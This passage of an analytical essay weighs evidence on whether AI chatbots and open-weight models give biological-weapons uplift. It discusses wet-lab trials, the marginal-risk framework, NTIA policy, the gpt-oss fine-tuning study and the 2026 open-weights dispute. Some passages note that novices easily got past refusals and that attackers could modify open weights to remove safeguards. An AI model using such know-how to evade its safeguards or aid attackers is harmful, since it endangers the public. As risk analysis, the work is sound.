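Active Site explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so it is small and one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially. Multiplying is only approximate, partly because participants had to succeed with cells before they could attempt virus production. If success at virus production and at assembling DNA were unrelated, about 3% of the group with models and 2% of the control group would have completed all three tasks. The actual rates were two to three times as high, probably because the same able people tended to succeed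 at both. Multiplying average success rates, as in the 1% example above, can therefore understate the risk from the most capable novices.

Even a large gain in the laboratory might not raise the risk of an outbreak in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial showed a fivefold uplift.

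Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial cannot show whether AI helps attackers acquire them, which Narayanan and Kapoor had called the real question. It also left out release and simplified some tasks. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity work. Each had a representative on the advisory board, and the team consulted funders about the design. The funders had little room to influence the result, because the main outcome was registered in advance and the samples were assessed blind.

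### Why so few succeeded

The trial seemed at first to support the view that practical skill is the main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and the participants with access to models considered them less useful as the weeks went by. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong advice on assembling DNA.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to examine that task more closely. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right ones. Only 12 produced the correct DNA, which suggested that most had failed in the laboratory work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in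 their last attempt. On that count, as many as 41% of those who could have succeeded did so.

The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, since those who chose correctly were probably more capable in general. Still, many failures came before any manual skill was needed, and better advice could have prevented at least some of them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it still needs to be tested in a trial with people in a laboratory.

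The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported stronger results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates models above PhD-level experts at writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. It also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Their success does not by itself show that AI helped, because five people in Active Site's control group completed the core tasks without any model.

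### Newer models and trained biologists

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published lessons from one of the trial's co-authors. The result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. But participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well (40% never uploaded an image), so such trials could understate what the models make possible. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. The co-author recommended running such trials about twice a year.

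Developers are also testing models without a human novice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The workflow used harmless organisms. A simulation can reveal bad decisions like those in the DNA task, but leaves out the physical handling of cells and samples.

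No published randomized trial appears to have tested whether models help trained biologists in a laboratory. METR called for pilots of such studies but warned that experts are harder to recruit and that success in novel research is harder to define. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. For someone with a 50% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, raising the chance of planning successfully from 50% to 75%, as in the novice's case, would raise the overall chance of success from 25% to 37.5%. That absolute increase is 50 times the novice's, though the proportional increase is the same.

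## How much risk an open model adds

Uplift trials measure how much chatbots in general add to a person's abilities. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much that particular model would add, since an attacker may already have other chatbots. Kapoor and colleagues devised their six-step framework to answer this question. They based it on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how.

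### The six steps

Kapoor and Narayanan applied their framework to seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse, and marked each step as clearly addressed, partly addressed or absent. For bioweapons, they chose Gopal and colleagues' exercise with two versions of Llama 2.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst specifies who the attackers are, what resources they have and what they would do, because a lone amateur and a state laboratory need different things from a chatbot. Gopal and colleagues received full credit here. Their threat was people without training who obtain or make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.
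2. Existing risk. The analyst describes how likely such an attack is without open models. Kapoor and colleagues marked this absent, since the study did not discuss how a rogue individual would attempt bioterrorism by other means.
3. Existing defences. These are the obstacles an attacker already faces. Gopal and colleagues received partial credit for mentioning how little is known about suitable viruses, how few researchers can assemble an influenza virus, and the immunity that past outbreaks have left. They did not mention controls on buying raw materials or DNA synthesizers, or discuss how well any of the obstacles work.
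4. Evidence of marginal risk. The analyst compares what attackers can do with the open model and without it. This was absent too. The study had no comparison with the internet, and it did not examine whether people could get the same help from a closed model by evading its safeguards.
5. Ease of defending. New defences might cancel some of the added risk. Gopal and colleagues had proposed liability and compulsory insurance, but Kapoor and colleagues marked this step absent because the study gave no evidence that either would work, especially against well-funded attackers.
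6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on. Kapoor and colleagues found no analysis of how capabilities would develop, or of whether models could help cause new kinds of pandemic as well as known ones.

Two of these marks look harsh. A phishing study got some credit for ease of defending partly because it discussed how to govern AI models, but Gopal and colleagues discussed that too. They also explained one of their main assumptions, that a current model receiving only openly malicious requests can stand in for a better-protected future one. But the low mark for evidence of marginal risk is fair, because everyone in their study had a chatbot.

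Kapoor and colleagues judged six of the seven studies incomplete, and therefore insufficient evidence, though not necessarily wrong. The complete study was about computer-generated sexual imagery of children. Researchers could count such images on real forums (under 1% of the abuse material there was photorealistic and computer-generated) and trace most of them to a family of open models. Nobody can study bioweapons this way unless there have been attacks, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

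Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged that open models add little risk from automated searches for software flaws, since defenders can run the same searches, but considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. People can adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and amateurs find the adapted versions much easier to use than Photoshop. The models run on ordinary phones and laptops, so it is too late to stop them spreading.

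Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that existing research could not establish how much open models add to the risk of bioweapons, which is different from finding that they add little.

### Two baselines

"Marginal risk" can mean the risk an open model adds compared with the internet alone or compared with a closed model that has safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison, and the two are easy to confuse.

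A little algebra shows how the two are related. Let *s* be the share of would-be attackers who can draw up a workable plan with a search engine, and *o* the share who can do so with the open model. Suppose there is also a closed model at least as good as the open one, whose developer stops a share *g* of the attackers. Then

added risk compared with the internet = *o* − *s*

added risk compared with the closed model = *g* × (*o* − *s*)

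The second figure is smaller because the open model makes a difference only to the people whom the closed model's developer stops, and who would otherwise go back to searching the web. (This assumes that they are about as able as the rest.) With invented numbers for 100 would-be attackers, 10 of whom would succeed with a search engine:

| Situation | Succeed with open model | Stopped by closed model's developer | Added to internet | Added to closed model |
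|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak open model, leaky safeguards | 15 | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| Better open model, leaky safeguards | 30 | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Better open model, strong safeguards | 30 | 90% | 20 | 18 |

The open model is the same in the last two rows, but it adds far more risk in the last one because the closed model's developer has become better at stopping attackers. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of open ones, including those already released, which nobody can recall or monitor. If closed models become more capable but stay poorly guarded, attackers will use those, and open models will add less risk.

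In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that open and closed release might not differ much in safety. That is right if *g* is small. The trial by Zhang and colleagues supports them on refusals, since most novices had no trouble getting past these. But Narayanan and Kapoor also named monitoring as a notable potential advantage of closed models. A developer can judge an account by hundreds of its queries, which is much easier than judging a single request, and the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers had published almost nothing about how well monitoring works, apart from a blog post on Microsoft's and OpenAI's efforts against hacking groups.

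### Objections to marginal-risk reasoning

Suppose each of ten successive open models adds 10% to the risk that existed before it. Each release looks acceptable next to the previous one, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1 to the tenth power). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, warns about this in general terms. Analysts can partly address the problem by also using a fixed baseline, such as the internet before chatbots, and Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines. A fixed baseline would reveal the accumulated risk, but it would give the tenth developer little reason to withhold a model, because the other nine would still be in circulation.

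Kapoor and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a risk is not evidence of safety, but their advice to governments is harder to defend. They suggest that policymakers consider further intervention once research has reduced the uncertainty, if it shows that the marginal risk is large enough to worry about. Waiting is riskier with open models than with products a company can withdraw, because nobody can withdraw released weights. The best defense of their advice is that premature rules also do harm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models could hardly comply with a rule that made them responsible for what others do with the models, and Gopal and colleagues had proposed something close to that. Testing a model before its release avoids much of this dilemma, since a bad result can still change the decision to release it.

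*marginal risk is bs*, an online post, makes a moral objection to the marginal risk argument. It imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, and asks whether a second, equally careless laboratory would make this acceptable. It would not, but the example doesn't quite fit, because each laboratory's marginal risk is high. Together they have a 1.99% monthly chance of starting a pandemic, so each adds nearly a full percentage point. An open model that merely duplicates another is more like a second shop selling the same poison to the same customer. Closing one shop saves nobody, though few people would call its owner blameless. The objection therefore holds in a narrower form. A low marginal risk is a reason to doubt that restricting one developer would achieve much, but that developer still has a duty to reduce the risk.

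Gopal and colleagues could also reply that their paper was about future models, as its title indicates, and that nobody can produce evidence about a model that does not exist yet. Kapoor and colleagues do allow for forecasts, in their step on uncertainty and assumptions, and they expected marginal risk to change as models improved. Still, a study of future models will always look weak at the fourth step. The best substitute is probably to test today's closed models, because open ones tend to catch up. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK's AISI that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in July 2026. That estimate is for cyberattack skills, and the gap in biology could differ.

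Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge some limits of their framework. It does not weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, or account for the downsides of not releasing it, so it cannot determine whether a model should be released. It covers only known threats. Although it can show that developers and other companies need to coordinate, it cannot make them do so.

### Use by government and developers

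After a US government consultation on open models that drew 332 comments, NTIA adopted marginal risk as its standard in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). Commenters generally agreed with the approach. In a note to the background chapter, NTIA quoted many of them, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which credited Kapoor and colleagues by name. The agreement was not entirely independent, because GitHub, Meta and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which NTIA also quoted, had each employed at least one of the Kapoor paper's 25 authors.

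NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- it is greater for open models than for closed ones;
- it is greater for foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines;
- it is greater for future open models than for those already released.

Under this demanding test, an open model that greatly helped novices would add no marginal risk if an equally helpful one were already in circulation. NTIA warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model.

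NTIA was inconsistent about biological and other unconventional weapons. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over information on the internet, but also wrote on the same page that the comparison between open models and other sources, including search engines, "remains unclear". The second statement fits the evidence of early 2024 much better, because the RAND and OpenAI studies were too small to rule out uplift.

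NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, track how long open models take to match closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risk grew. It also conceded that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released.

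A year later OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing its own open model, gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that attackers could not modify the model enough to reach OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

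In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss after modifying it as a skilled, well-funded attacker might. In biology, the modified model beat OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was generally stronger than the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, but on most tests at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. They noted that they had not modified the rival models in the same way, so they were underestimating what attackers could get from those models.

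This is a marginal-risk assessment of the kind missing in 2023, but its baselines are narrow. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker might extract from a closed model. This treats *g* as zero in the formula above. The comparison shows that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 overall, but it does not measure how much gpt-oss would help people whom o3's safeguards would have stopped. By then OpenAI was treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The study also relied on test questions and included no trial in which people used the model.

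### The 2026 dispute

The argument resumed in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, performed nearly as well as the best American models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), its release set off an industry campaign to defend open models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They admitted that open models carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody controls the weights after release, but opposed a ban. They argued that closed models are not inherently safe either, and that defenders need access to models as good as the attackers'. They used cybersecurity as their example and did not mention biology.

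Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that he had never wanted a ban. He wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thought the tests should determine whether open ones were riskier. His proposal resembles Kapoor and colleagues' demand for evidence, but it would require developers to produce the evidence before release. Amodei also doubted that wide access would help defenders in biology, because a capable model might let attackers act quickly, while defending against a new pathogen would take years even in the best case. In the framework's terms, this disagreement is about ease of defending. Biology does look much less favourable to defenders than software, where they can often fix a flaw soon after finding it. Both sides had commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the letter's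 signatories release open models or build products on them.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) uses marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a model needs. Open models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, while those well below would get simplified evaluations. According to the framework, most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. The scale is practical, but it could miss the case in the last row of the table above. An open model well behind the best closed model can still add a lot of risk if it is good enough to help an attacker and the closed model is well guarded.

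### From marginal risk to resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan's later writing focuses less on comparing models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. They accept that it may transform society but reject the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply addressed to them by name, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. Biosecurity is a good example for the reply to use because a human attacker with a helpful chatbot does not need superintelligence.

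On 10 November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a nonprofit research organization, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani, who had led the 2024 paper with Kapoor. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than the pace of progress in capabilities does. They want a broad range of defences, of which alignment (making models behave as intended) is only one. They write that resilience is "the most neglected component today" and must become central.

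Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise resilience because they held in 2024 that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model. For biological weapons, resilience would presumably mean measures such as screening DNA orders and producing vaccines faster. These would help whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or none, so governments could start on them before working out the marginal risk of open models. But the defences take time to build, and open models released in the meantime cannot be withdrawn. If Amodei is right that attackers have the advantage in biology, the argument for resilience may also support delaying the release of some open models until the defences are ready.
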